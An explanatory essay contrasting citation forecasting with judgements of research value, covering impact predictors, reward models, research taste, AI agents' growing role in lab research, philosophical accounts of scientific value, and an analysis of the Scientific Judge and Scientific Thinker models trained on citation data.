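# Forecasting which research will be popular and judging which research is worth doing

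## Citations, impact predictors and research taste

Forecasting which research will attract attention is an established part of the study of science, and it usually means predicting citations. Judging which research is worth doing is a separate skill, which researchers learn mostly by practice and seldom measure. AI systems that carry out research have brought the two together, because somebody has to decide what these systems work on. Predicting citations is one of the few judgements about research that a computer can learn from plentiful data.

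Suppose an AI system has 1,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models, and can complete only one of two projects in that time. One is a new variant of a popular method for training language models to reason step by step. The other is a study of why a monitoring tool that many laboratories rely on misses certain failures. If the system knew for certain that later papers would cite the reasoning method more, it would know something about how the field will respond, but not which project would do more good or whether another group would do the same work anyway.

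### Citation counts and the models that predict them

A work's citation count is the number of later works that list it in their references. Services such as Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar compile these counts automatically, but their totals differ because they index different sets of documents. Raw counts favour older papers and larger fields. Analysts therefore often count only the citations from a fixed period, such as the first two years after publication, or compare a paper only with others from the same field and year. Some prefer the citation rate. A paper with 30 citations after six months and one with 300 after five years have both averaged five a month.

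Every citation adds one to a paper's count, whatever the reason for it. An author may cite a paper because its result supports their argument, because they used its software, out of courtesy, or because it is wrong. Citations are also counted for individual documents. A research direction, meaning a question or line of work that a researcher or an AI system could pursue, has no citations until people publish on it, and comparing directions by citations requires first deciding which papers belong to each.

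An impact predictor is a model that estimates the future citations, acceptance or attention of a paper, an idea or a topic. Topic predictors typically use the number of papers that mentioned each topic in each past year to forecast the numbers for coming years. Some instead use a network of concepts, in which two concepts are linked if a paper mentions both, and estimate which missing links will appear. Predictors for single papers use the title and abstract, and sometimes the full text, the authors' records or the citations from the first few months. They predict a citation count, a rank within the field, or which of two papers will be cited more. An acceptance predictor uses a manuscript to estimate the probability that a conference or journal will accept it, so it forecasts the decision of a few referees.

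How hard it is to predict citations depends on what the model receives. A model given a finished paper and its first year of citations already has much of the information it needs, but the system with 1,000 GPU hours receives only a paragraph about work nobody has begun. That paragraph doesn't show how well the authors will execute the idea, how clearly they will write or how well known they are, all of which affect citations. Language models are also harder to test fairly, because their training text may include later literature that praises a paper. A fair test uses papers that appeared after the training data ends.

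### Reward models and pairwise accuracy

Developers can also use a predictor's scores to train something else. A reward model is a model whose scores serve to train another model. In a common recipe, developers collect pairs of items, say two research proposals, with a label that marks the better one by some standard. They then train the reward model to give each item a single number, *s*, and convert the gap between two numbers into a probability that item A is the better:

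P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model over many pairs so that the formula assigns a higher probability to the item with the label. Then a second model writes proposals, the reward model scores them, and a training procedure makes the second model more likely to write high-scoring proposals.

This procedure doesn't check whether the labels reflect the right standard. If the label marks the paper with more citations, the second model learns to propose whatever the reward model predicts a field will cite. Researchers have already trained judges on citation data in this way. Labels based on an expert's preference would instead train the second model to propose what experts favor. Either way, the label is a measurable proxy for the quantity that matters.

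The usual test of such a judge is pairwise accuracy, which is how often it picks the item in a pair that the reference label marks as better. Random guessing would score about 50%. Some stricter tests show each pair twice, in opposite orders, and give credit only when the judge is right both times, which lowers the score for random guessing to 25%.

A pairwise accuracy of 70% can mean different things depending on the pairs. Telling a paper with 500 citations from one with two is much easier than telling one with 40 from one with 35. An AI system choosing its next project will often face the harder comparison, because the weak candidates are already gone, so accuracy on a broad mix of pairs may overstate how useful the judge would be for that choice. Pairwise accuracy also counts all errors equally, so confusing two middling ideas lowers the score as much as passing over the best idea.

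### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean skill at choosing problems, approaches and experiments. Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, describes it as judging, before the outcomes are known, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and cites a 1986 talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI systems plan experiments, also count interpreting results as taste. This addition is sensible because a researcher's conclusions from one experiment largely determine the next experiment.

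The three kinds of choice are easiest to tell apart in a single project. The researcher chooses a problem by deciding to study the faulty monitoring tool instead of spending the same hours on the reasoning method. The researcher then chooses an approach, which could be to collect real failures that the tool missed and look for a pattern, to create failures on purpose and see which ones the tool misses, or to examine the tool's internal workings. A researcher who decides to create failures still has to choose an experiment. Planting 50 known faults in a small test set might take an afternoon, while retraining the whole tool on a new mixture of data might take 400 of the 1,000 hours.

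Much of the skill at that last stage lies in finding a test that takes few resources and shows whether a more demanding one is needed. Kanke argues that such a test is worth running only when nobody could take the result for granted, yet the researcher can still predict it well enough to base decisions on the prediction. An agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) can therefore run every experiment without a mistake and still waste its budget, if the results were predictable or if it was confidently wrong about them.

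Someone can be good at choosing experiments but poor at choosing problems, or the reverse. Feedback on an experiment may arrive within hours, so a person or a training procedure gets many chances to learn from it. It may take years to find out whether a problem was worth the effort, and people may still disagree then. Partly for this reason, experiment choice is easier to test, so Jaffe and Sherburn give every participant a fixed problem. It means little to say that a model has good research taste without stating which kind of choice was tested.

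### Why better choices act like more compute

AI research is largely experimental, and its experiments use compute, the processing time of expensive chips. If a laboratory has *C* GPU hours, each experiment takes *c* hours, and a fraction *p* of experiments yields something usable, the laboratory can expect *pC/c* usable results. With 1,000 hours, 20 hours per experiment and one success in ten, that makes five. A researcher whose choices succeed one time in five would get ten. Doubling the hours to 2,000 would have the same effect, as would designing tests that answer the same questions in 10 hours each. The formula is crude, because real experiments build on one another and some results matter far more than others, but it shows why people who forecast AI progress treat taste as a multiplier on hardware.

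Jaffe and Sherburn measure this idea with a compute multiplier, which is the compute an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute a model needs to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 GPU hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. These hours are serial, with one experiment at a time on one chip, so a multiplier of 2 means the model needs half the time on the same hardware. This is not equivalent to needing half the hardware for the same time, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

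The measurement requires a score that both parties are trying to reach, so it is better suited to choosing experiments within a problem than to choosing the problem. The reasoning method and the study of the monitoring tool, for example, have no common score. A system that answered an unimportant question in half the usual time would still get a high multiplier.

These choices matter more as the other work is automated. If a project takes 60 hours of programming and 40 hours of waiting for experiments, and agents cut the programming to six hours, the total falls from 100 hours to 46. Making the programming instant would then save only six more hours, while halving the number of experiments would save 20. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks, and that compute may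 limit progress more as other obstacles are removed.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, argues that automated research would hit sharply diminishing returns without better selection of experiments, because hardware is limited and each result takes time to arrive. Adding programmers, human or artificial, would not remove either limit. On this view, a forecast of AI progress depends heavily on whether AI systems become better than the best people at choosing experiments.

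This is a premise of a forecast, and it assumes that researchers' judgement can improve. If experienced researchers already pick close to the best experiments available, or if outcomes are mostly unpredictable, better judgement will help little. It also matters less when compute is plentiful, because a laboratory that can afford to run all its candidate experiments has less need to rank them. Something like this may already be happening. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and noted that its compute supply had also grown a great deal. But a laboratory cannot run everything at the scale of its largest models, where the choice remains expensive.

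### Who chooses the research now

AI systems do a large and growing part of the work in AI laboratories, but people still decide most of what that work is. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the announcement, people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. This is weak evidence on its own, because a decision that redirects a whole project may fit in one sentence. But it agrees with a risk assessment of agents inside four leading laboratories by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kanke reports that METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas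 or make budget decisions.

AI agents have quickly become better at carrying out research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November as a sequel to a report with the same main title, estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise can't be attributed to better models alone.

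Anthropic has a comparable figure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Only the top level includes identifying the problem without human involvement, and Anthropic places none of the work it measured there. Claude can therefore lead a task, in this sense, without having chosen it.

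Outsiders can only partly check these accounts. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

The line between people's research ideas and those of AI agents has begun to blur. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes what OpenAI's researchers said about two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One credited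 Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Colleagues in later-stage training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. Some researchers complained that the agents lack research taste, and one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

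## What will be popular and what is worth doing

An AI system choosing between the reasoning method and the study of the monitoring tool could make a popularity forecast, which is a prediction of how much a field will study, cite or discuss something. Or it could make a value judgement, which is an assessment of how much good a piece of research would do, given stated aims.

### How each answer can be wrong

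A complete popularity forecast specifies a work or research direction, a group of people, a measure and a deadline. One example is "Papers posted by the end of 2028 will cite this one at least 50 times", which anyone can check in 2029 by counting citations. A forecast that a field will embrace a result can be correct even if the result is wrong.

A value judgement has more parts. One way to write it is as an expected value:

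V_A(d) = Σ P(o | d) × v_A(o)

Here *d* is the research direction and the sum runs over its possible outcomes *o*. P(o | d) is the probability of an outcome if somebody does the work, and v_A(o) is how good that outcome would be by the aims *A*.

Suppose the monitoring study has a 25% chance of finding out why the tool misses failures, and otherwise only rules out one explanation. A laboratory that relies on the tool might give the first outcome 80 points and the second 4, so the study's expected value is 23 points. If the reasoning method has a 90% chance of a small gain, which the laboratory values at 10 points, its expected value is 9. A university group that studies how models reason might give 10 points to finding the fault, none to ruling out an explanation and 30 to the reasoning gain. For that group, the study's expected value is 2.5 points and the method's is 27. The two groups rank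 the projects differently because they want different things, and neither has made a mistake.

Still, this doesn't make value a matter of opinion. If the true chance of finding the fault is 2%, the study is worth about 5.5 points to the laboratory, and the reasoning method is the better choice even by the laboratory's own aims. Whether the laboratory is right about this doesn't depend on how many people in the field agree with it.

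Value judgements are also harder to score. Research that was worth trying can still fail, nobody records many of its effects, and people have to state their aims before anyone can check a judgement. The formula also leaves out what other researchers would have done anyway, which affects counterfactual value.

### Popular or not, valuable or not

If the aims are reliable knowledge and better medicine, history has examples of research that was only popular, only valuable, both, or neither. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, was both popular and valuable. Other papers have cited the 2021 article describing it tens of thousands of times, and biologists use its predictions in everyday work.

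Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman's 2005 paper on messenger RNA was valuable, but few people noticed it at the time. It showed that a chemical change to the molecule made it much less likely to set off an immune reaction. Fifteen years later, the two leading mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 relied on this kind of change, and in 2023 Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize.

Research on polywater was popular but had little value. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported that water condensed in very thin glass tubes turned into a dense, syrupy new form. Laboratories around the world published hundreds of papers on it, until chemists traced the strange properties to impurities.

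The last combination, neglected work of little value, gets less attention because it leaves few traces. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi describes a case in *The Republic of Science* (1962). Lord Rayleigh published experiments in 1947 that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing far more energy to a metal wire than physics allowed. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiment, but none believed the result or thought it worth repeating, and they appear to have missed nothing by ignoring it.

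A work can move from one of these combinations to another over time. A 2005 forecast that the mRNA paper would get few citations in its first years would have been accurate, but an accurate forecast for 2025 would have been much higher.

### The case for treating them as one question

There is a serious argument that a forecast of citations, made properly, already is a judgement of value. It goes roughly like this:

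1. Research has value through what other people do with it. A result that nobody uses changes nothing.
2. Researchers cite the work they use, so citations record use.
3. One use is worth about as much as another, at least on average and within one field.
4. Expected citations therefore measure expected value.

People who make the argument often leave out the third step, but the conclusion needs it.

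Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, give the argument a precise form. They define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they define the impact of a paper *p* as

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

where c_t(p) is the number of new citations the paper receives in year *t* and E marks an expected value. A judge's capability is then its pairwise accuracy, where the better paper is the one with the larger I and the pairs are matched by field and date. On this definition, a judge that always knew which paper would collect more citations would get full marks, whatever else it failed to notice.

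Three features make this stronger than the crude claim that famous papers are good papers. The comparison stays within a field. The sum has no end date, so it includes the mRNA paper's late citations, although in practice any count has to stop after some number of years. And the judgement comes from a whole community, many of whose members have relied on the papers they cite for some of their own work.

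Tong and colleagues also cite David Hume for the view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Immanuel Kant for the view that taste is a shared sense that considers how others might judge. They argue that in science, researchers express this verdict through their long-term interactions, and that citations are one signal of it. If there is no standard above the community's verdict, it makes little sense to ask whether the community was wrong.

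The authors qualify their definition by calling citations an imperfect form of feedback and saying that taste may include more than they measured, such as judging whether an experiment is feasible. This suggests a weaker claim, that citations are *evidence* of value even if value doesn't consist of them. That is much easier to defend, but it depends on how well citations match value in practice, which no definition can settle.

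### Testing the premises

A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Let *U* be the number of times people use a piece of research, *w* the average value of a use, *r* the average number of citations each use produces, and *N* the number of citations that reflect no use at all. Then the value is V = wU and the citation count is C = rU + N, which together give

V = (w / r) × (C − N)

Ranking papers by citations (*C*) is guaranteed to match ranking them by value (*V*) only if all the papers have the same value per use (*w*), share of uses cited (*r*) and number of courtesy citations (*N*). Suppose researchers use the reasoning method 100 times, cite it for 90 of those uses and add 60 courtesy citations. It then has 150 citations, and if each use is worth one point, its value is 100 points. Engineers use the monitoring study 40 times, but it gets only 15 citations, ten from those uses and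 five from courtesy. If each use prevents a failure and is therefore worth five points, the study's value is 200 points.

Errors like these don't cancel over many papers the way random errors tend to, because *r* is systematically low wherever a result's users don't write papers. Doctors, engineers and civil servants may rely on a result for years without citing it. A result can also be valuable because it stops people from using something. By identifying the impurities in polywater, chemists ended a literature that would otherwise have kept citing work on the subject, perhaps including their own.

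Research can also be valuable without being used. The physicist Victor Weisskopf argued in 1964 that relativity had little relevance to most scientific work outside his own field, but that its insight into space and time would have justified a very large effort. Someone could defend the first premise, that research is valuable only through use, by counting every reader's understanding as a use. That is reasonable, but readers who merely understand research don't cite it.

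The second premise has a further problem, besides citations made out of courtesy or to criticise. Polanyi pointed out that no scientist properly understands more than a tiny part of science, so each endorses most of the others' opinions at second hand. A hundred citations may therefore rest on a handful of people who checked the work, and the citation count doesn't show how many did. Polanyi did not think this made scientific opinion unreliable, because specialists' areas of competence overlap, so every part of science has some people able to judge it, and their judgements spread from one field to the next.

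The third premise fails most clearly when results do harm. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in 2010, after many parents had refused the vaccine. Researchers have cited the paper more than a thousand times, often to refute it. A paper like this has a negative *w*, but every citation still adds one to its citation count.

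### Hume's judges and Kant's shared sense

Hume and Kant didn't quite hold that a community's verdict settles the matter, so the appeal to philosophy doesn't clearly save the argument. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the 1757 essay that Tong and colleagues cite, Hume holds that few people are qualified to judge a work of art. A true critic needs good sense, a delicate perception of small qualities, practice, wide experience comparing works and freedom from prejudice. The standard is the joint verdict of such people, "wherever they are to be found". A citation count, by contrast, includes anyone who publishes and gives more weight to those who publish more.

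Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask that is supposed to be excellent. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them. A good forecaster of the group's reaction would have predicted the laughter, but the two men were right about the wine. When the cask is emptied, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, only harder to prove.

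Hume gives Tong and colleagues more support elsewhere in the essay. He trusts admiration that lasts through changes of fashion, which favours their unlimited time horizon, and he thinks people of good taste gradually persuade others. But he says this about poetry and oratory. He says nearly the opposite about science, that nothing has proved more subject to "the revolutions of chance and fashion". He thinks a nation can easily be mistaken about which philosopher to admire, but not for long about a favourite poet. He may have been too pessimistic about science, since modern science has experiments that the systems he had in mind lacked. Still, his essay gives little reason to apply the argument about poetry to scientific papers.

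Counting only citations from qualified judges might well improve the measure, but somebody would have to identify those judges without using their own citation counts, or the method would be circular. Hume thought that who is qualified is a question of fact, which people must debate using evidence.

Kant's shared sense is even less like a count. In the *Analytic of Aesthetic Judgement* (1790), he says that someone who calls a thing beautiful claims that everyone *ought* to agree, not that everyone *will*. This is very close to the difference between a value judgement and a popularity forecast. Tong and colleagues are right that Kant tells the person judging to consider how others might see the object, but he means the judgements others could make more than those they actually make. He also requires people to judge for themselves. *Autonomy and Community in Kant's Theory of Taste* quotes a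 passage in which someone who doesn't find a poem beautiful will not let a hundred admirers force approval on him.

### Other accounts of scientific value

If citations don't define value, researchers need another way to judge it. Polanyi drew three criteria from science's own standards, which were plausibility, scientific value and originality. A contribution has to be plausible enough to take seriously. Its scientific value depends on its accuracy, its importance to the wider system of knowledge and the intrinsic interest of its subject. A field can be weaker on one of these and stronger on another. Biology is less accurate than physics, for example, but living things are more interesting in themselves than the objects physics studies, and physics makes up for this with its accuracy and broad theory. Originality depends on how much a discovery should surprise other scientists. The first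 two criteria encourage researchers to conform, while originality rewards dissent.

Polanyi left it to scientific opinion to apply these criteria, and admitted that it sometimes suppresses good work for a while. He thought keeping out cranks justified this. He objected much more strongly to judging research by its benefits to the public, which he called impossible to predict. For example, in January 1945 neither he nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity, and the atomic bomb exploded within months.

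Relativity is an extreme case of research whose uses were hard to foresee. It was easy to foresee what a polio vaccine would be for. Polanyi himself left out of his argument the large amount of research in industrial and government laboratories, where people do choose projects for their uses. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but wants a more moderate version of his main conclusions.

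Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, thought outsiders had to have a say in judging a field. *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (Weinberg, 1963) separates internal criteria, which cover whether a field is ripe for progress and its people are competent, from external criteria, which cover why anyone should pursue it. The external criteria are technological, social and scientific merit, and Weinberg measures scientific merit by how much a field contributes to the fields around it. He thought a field's own experts could apply the internal criteria, but considered them poor judges of the external ones because they share the same enthusiasms. He also worried that referees check whether a paper follows their community's rules but seldom consider whether those rules are good.

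This directly challenges using citations to judge whether research is worth doing, since most citations come from within a field. Counting only citations from other fields would come closer to measuring Weinberg's scientific merit, but it would still be a poor measure of the research's value to technology or human welfare.

Weinberg then graded five fields. He gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit and wanted it to have as much public money as it could absorb. High-energy physics, which studies the smallest particles, had excellent people and plenty to do, but he rated it poorly because it seemed remote from other sciences and from human needs, and used a great deal of talent. Weisskopf, then head of the particle-physics laboratory CERN, accepted the criteria but rejected the grade. In *Two Open Letters* (1964), he and Weinberg disagree about what "remote" means. Weisskopf argued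 that protons and neutrons are the basis of all matter, so questions about their structure are central to science. Weinberg replied that few other fields were held up by the lack of answers, whereas in 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom had held up all of physical science.

So Weinberg's criteria don't produce a ranking by themselves. People also have to decide how urgent the work is and whether depth matters more than immediate usefulness to neighbouring fields. Each man rated his own field highly, which may not be a coincidence. Weinberg gave nuclear energy strong marks and admitted that he was biased. He also conceded that the bearing of one science on another often becomes clear only long afterwards. He wrote that nobody could have guessed that nuclear magnetic resonance would become a tool for working out chemical structures. He therefore proposed applying the external criteria only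 to expensive projects and letting cheap research go ahead on its internal merits.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), starts from the fact that most truths are not worth finding, such as the exact number of grains in a handful of sand. He argues that a truth is significant because it helps answer questions people care about, for practical reasons or out of curiosity, and that these questions change with time and place. He compares science to mapmaking, where no single map is best for every purpose. In his view, the right research agenda is the one that representatives of different groups would choose after learning what the sciences could offer and what the other groups need.

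Kitcher says openly whose aims count, while Polanyi mostly leaves that to scientists. But the deliberation Kitcher describes is an ideal, so nobody can look up its result. Even well-informed representatives would have to guess where a line of research might lead, as Polanyi and Russell did, and the representatives might also agree on bad aims. A real panel could approximate the deliberation, but its members' knowledge and bargaining power would affect the result.

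### A perfect citation oracle

If an oracle could read any research proposal and predict exactly how many citations the finished paper would receive in each future year, it would get a perfect score for judgement under Tong and colleagues' definition.

The oracle would need a great deal of knowledge. To predict that a paper on a treatment will have 4,000 citations, it might need to know whether the treatment works. A researcher could extract some of this knowledge by asking about two imaginary papers, one reporting that the treatment works and one reporting that it fails, and comparing the predicted citation counts. Real impact predictors may likewise learn something about quality in learning to predict attention.

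But a citation count alone wouldn't show why people cited the paper. Four thousand citations might come from doctors testing a cure, laboratories pursuing a false discovery like polywater, or critics of a harmful mistake. The count would also leave out users who never publish, and the researcher couldn't use it to choose her aims or to tell whether somebody else would have written much the same paper a month later. If she only wanted to influence the literature, she could mostly rely on the oracle's numbers. For most other aims, the numbers would help, but she would still have to make a value judgement.

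Suppose all researchers consult the oracle before choosing between two topics, and they all join whichever one it predicts will be more popular. The prediction will then come true either way. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to choose one prediction over the other, even if one topic is worth far more.

### Judges who predict one another

The economist John Maynard Keynes described a milder version of this problem in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936). He compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition who pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the entrant whose choice comes closest to the average preference of all the entrants. A sensible entrant ignores her own preference and tries to guess what the others will pick. Since they are doing the same, she has to guess what they expect the others to pick,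 and so on.

A field can end up in the same position if researchers choose topics mainly for their expected citations. Suppose that 70 of 100 researchers privately think the monitoring study is more worthwhile, but only 10% of last year's papers were on that kind of work. Each researcher concludes that colleagues prefer the reasoning method and chooses it too. Next year's papers then seem to confirm that the field prefers it. An impact predictor trained on those papers could be very accurate, but nobody would learn from it that most of the researchers think the monitoring study is more worthwhile.

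How long this lasts depends on how much weight people give their own judgement. Let *a* be the share of work that goes to monitoring each year, *m* the share of researchers who privately favour it, and λ the weight they put on their own view instead of last year's pattern:

a(next year) = λm + (1 − λ) × a(this year)

If *m* is 70% and *a* starts at 10%, the share reaches about 68% after five years when λ is one half, but only 35% when λ is one tenth. When λ is zero, it stays at 10%. In this model, even a little independent judgement eventually corrects the pattern, but slowly, and only towards what researchers privately believe, which may also be wrong.

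Experiments can fail, which gives science another source of correction that Keynes's beauty contest lacks. Methods that don't work tend to lose their users eventually, even if researchers expected each other to keep using them. Refuting a popular result can also win many citations, so even a researcher who cares only about being cited sometimes has a reason to check whether such a result is true. She has much less reason to check whether a topic that nobody discusses deserves more attention.

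## Models trained to predict what a field will cite

Tong and colleagues, who define taste as forecasting citations, trained one language model, Scientific Judge, to make the forecasts and used it to train another, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. They posted the paper in March 2026 and later revised it, adding new test sets and stronger competitors, so some results exist in two versions.

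### Building the judge

The training data came from arXiv, a server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, often before a journal accepts them. The team collected citation counts for 2.3 million of these papers and kept the 2.1 million from 2024 or earlier. They paired papers from the same subcategory that appeared at about the same time and labelled the one with more citations as better.

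They left out close calls. If c_hi is the higher citation count in a pair and c_lo the lower, they kept the pair only if

c_hi − c_lo ≥ 8 and (c_hi − c_lo) / c_hi ≥ 0.3

Papers with 40 and 25 citations make a valid pair, but papers with 40 and 35 don't. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics and about 10% from computer science.

These labels only roughly match the team's own definition of impact, which adds up a paper's expected citations over all future years. That sum can be infinite, so they compare papers by how the difference between their totals develops:

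a ranks above b if lim (N → ∞) [I_N(a) − I_N(b)] > 0

Here I_N is the expected total after N years. Suppose paper A gets two citations a year forever, while paper B gets 100 in its first year and one a year after that. A overtakes B in year 100, so by the definition A has more impact. But a training label comes from the citation counts on a single date, and a label from any of the first 98 years would rank B higher.

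The judge receives the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, and the instructions ask which one has the higher citation count. It writes out some reasoning and then answers A or B. During training it makes eight attempts at each pair. An attempt earns a reward R of 1 for the right letter and 0 for the wrong one, and the training method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the others in the group:

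advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If six of the eight attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that pair. The reward depends only on the letter, not on whether the reasoning was good.

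### How often the judge is right

In the revised paper, the judge built on Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, picks the more cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, without special training on citations, gets 81.6%. Both scores use the stricter rule that a model must pick the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would get 25%.

The judge's lead is 11 pairs out of 1,000, which could easily be luck. The lead was bigger in the earlier version, where the same kind of judge scored 80.6% and the best general model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.7%. General models seem to be gaining most of this skill without special training. A small judge is still useful because running it many thousands of times takes little compute.

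The weakest models improved the most. In the earlier version, a model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 7% to 72%. But 7% is far worse than guessing, probably because the untrained model often chose a paper based on its position. A model that always picked the first paper would score zero. So part of what the model learned was probably to ignore the order.

The test pairs are also easier than the training pairs. The two papers in a test pair must differ by at least 32 citations, and the less cited paper can have at most half as many as the other. Papers with 100 and 60 citations could be paired in training but not in the test.

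The judge can also benefit from hindsight. One test pair from 2018 consists of Open3D, a software library for three-dimensional data, and a narrower method. The judge correctly chose Open3D, but its written reasoning included the claim that the library had passed 10,000 citations on Google Scholar. Whether or not that number is right, the judge was using information about the library's later success, which someone choosing a project wouldn't have.

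Tong and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the model on 904 pairs of papers posted in 2025, using citation counts from 22 July 2026. On the 194 pairs from September to December, after the release of Qwen3-30B, training raised the model's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. That is close to the 83.4% it scored on papers from January to July, so memory can't explain most of the result.

However, the papers from those last four months had only about seven to eleven months to collect citations. The test shows that the judge can predict early attention, but it gives little evidence of whether the judge can predict the long-term impact in the definition. A paper like Karikó and Weissman's on mRNA would probably have lost on early citations.

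The judge might also be recognising famous laboratories. In one 2025 pair, it correctly chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a tool for extracting information from scientific text, and its reasoning mentioned "brand power". Tong and colleagues built two test sets to control for such explanations. In the first, which has 541 pairs, both papers have the same computer scientist as an author and appeared in the same quarter and subcategories. The other has 245 pairs on similar topics, which the team matched by turning each title and abstract into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.

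A judge relying only on professors' fame would have to guess on the author pairs, and one relying only on which broad topics were fashionable would lose most of its advantage on the topic pairs. Neither control is complete, because two papers by the same professor can have different co-authors, and a title can still contain the name of a well-known product.

The skill carries over only partly to other fields. In the earlier version, training the 30-billion-parameter model on computer science alone raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 65.8% in physics but lowered it from 70.5% to 63.9% in mathematics. On 160 pairs of biology papers, the revised judge trained on all the fields scored 70.6%, up from 65.0% before training, a difference of nine pairs.

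### Review scores and online attention

Tong and colleagues also tested whether a judge trained on citations would agree with reviewers. They used submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviewers' ratings. In the earlier version, training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 76.8% to 87.7% on 611 pairs.

These pairs were very easy to judge because the team dropped papers whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed, then kept only the top and bottom tenth by rating. The median gap in ratings was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. One pair consisted of a highly rated theory paper on neural networks and a rejected paper on building a list of emotional words in Amharic. Still, referees usually rate a paper before it has many citations, so the result is some evidence that the judge responds to what referees care about.

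The other comparison used Altmetric, a service that scores papers by their mentions in social media, news, blogs, patents and policy documents. The team paired 1,198 papers by subcategory and year, with scores at least 96 points apart in each pair, and found that the judge's training generalized to these pairs too. They note that the score measures attention, not scientific quality or benefit to society.

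It is tempting to read this as evidence that the judge has found some general quality that citations, reviews and online attention all reflect. To see the difficulty, let Q be a paper's quality and P its popular appeal, which might come from a fashionable topic, a famous laboratory or a catchy title. Each measure M then mixes the two:

M = aQ + bP + noise

The weights *a* and *b* differ between citations, review scores and Altmetric scores. As long as *b* is positive for all three, a judge that had learned only P would beat chance on each. So would a judge that had learned only Q. We therefore can't infer from success on all three measures which of the two a judge has learned.

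If anything, success on Altmetric points towards appeal, since few people who share a paper on social media have checked it. The score also includes patents and policy documents, which could reflect use by people who never write papers, but a paper can score highly without any of those. A better test would use pairs on which the measures disagree, such as an uncited paper that careful referees admired and a widely cited one that they disliked. A judge trained on citations would presumably prefer the cited paper, because training rewarded it only for doing so.

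One of the judge's correct answers shows the conflict. It chose a report on Kimi k1.5, a language model trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward), over a paper that used formal proofs to verify a learning method. It wrote of the other paper, "While rigorous and valuable, it is less likely to attract broad attention". The judge assessed the paper's value and forecast its popularity, but only the forecast earned a reward.

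### Ideas that nobody has tried

To train Scientific Thinker, the team gave a language model the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and asked for a follow-up idea with high academic value and potential impact. The model wrote several ideas for each paper, and Scientific Judge compared every idea with every other. For a group of G ideas, each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

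r_i = (number of ideas that i beats) / (G − 1)

The rewards then go through the same advantage formula as before. For example, suppose a small tournament starts from a paper about the reasoning method, and Thinker proposes four follow-ups.

| Idea | Beats | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reward unlikely but correct answers | B, C, D | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B: apply the method to finance | C, D | 0.67 | +0.45 |
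| C: make training faster | D | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D: find out why the method fails on some problems | none | 0.00 | −1.34 |

Thinker becomes more likely to write ideas like A and less likely to write ideas like D. The full tournament still works when the judge is inconsistent. If the judge preferred B to C, C to D and D to B, each of the three would get one win and the same reward.

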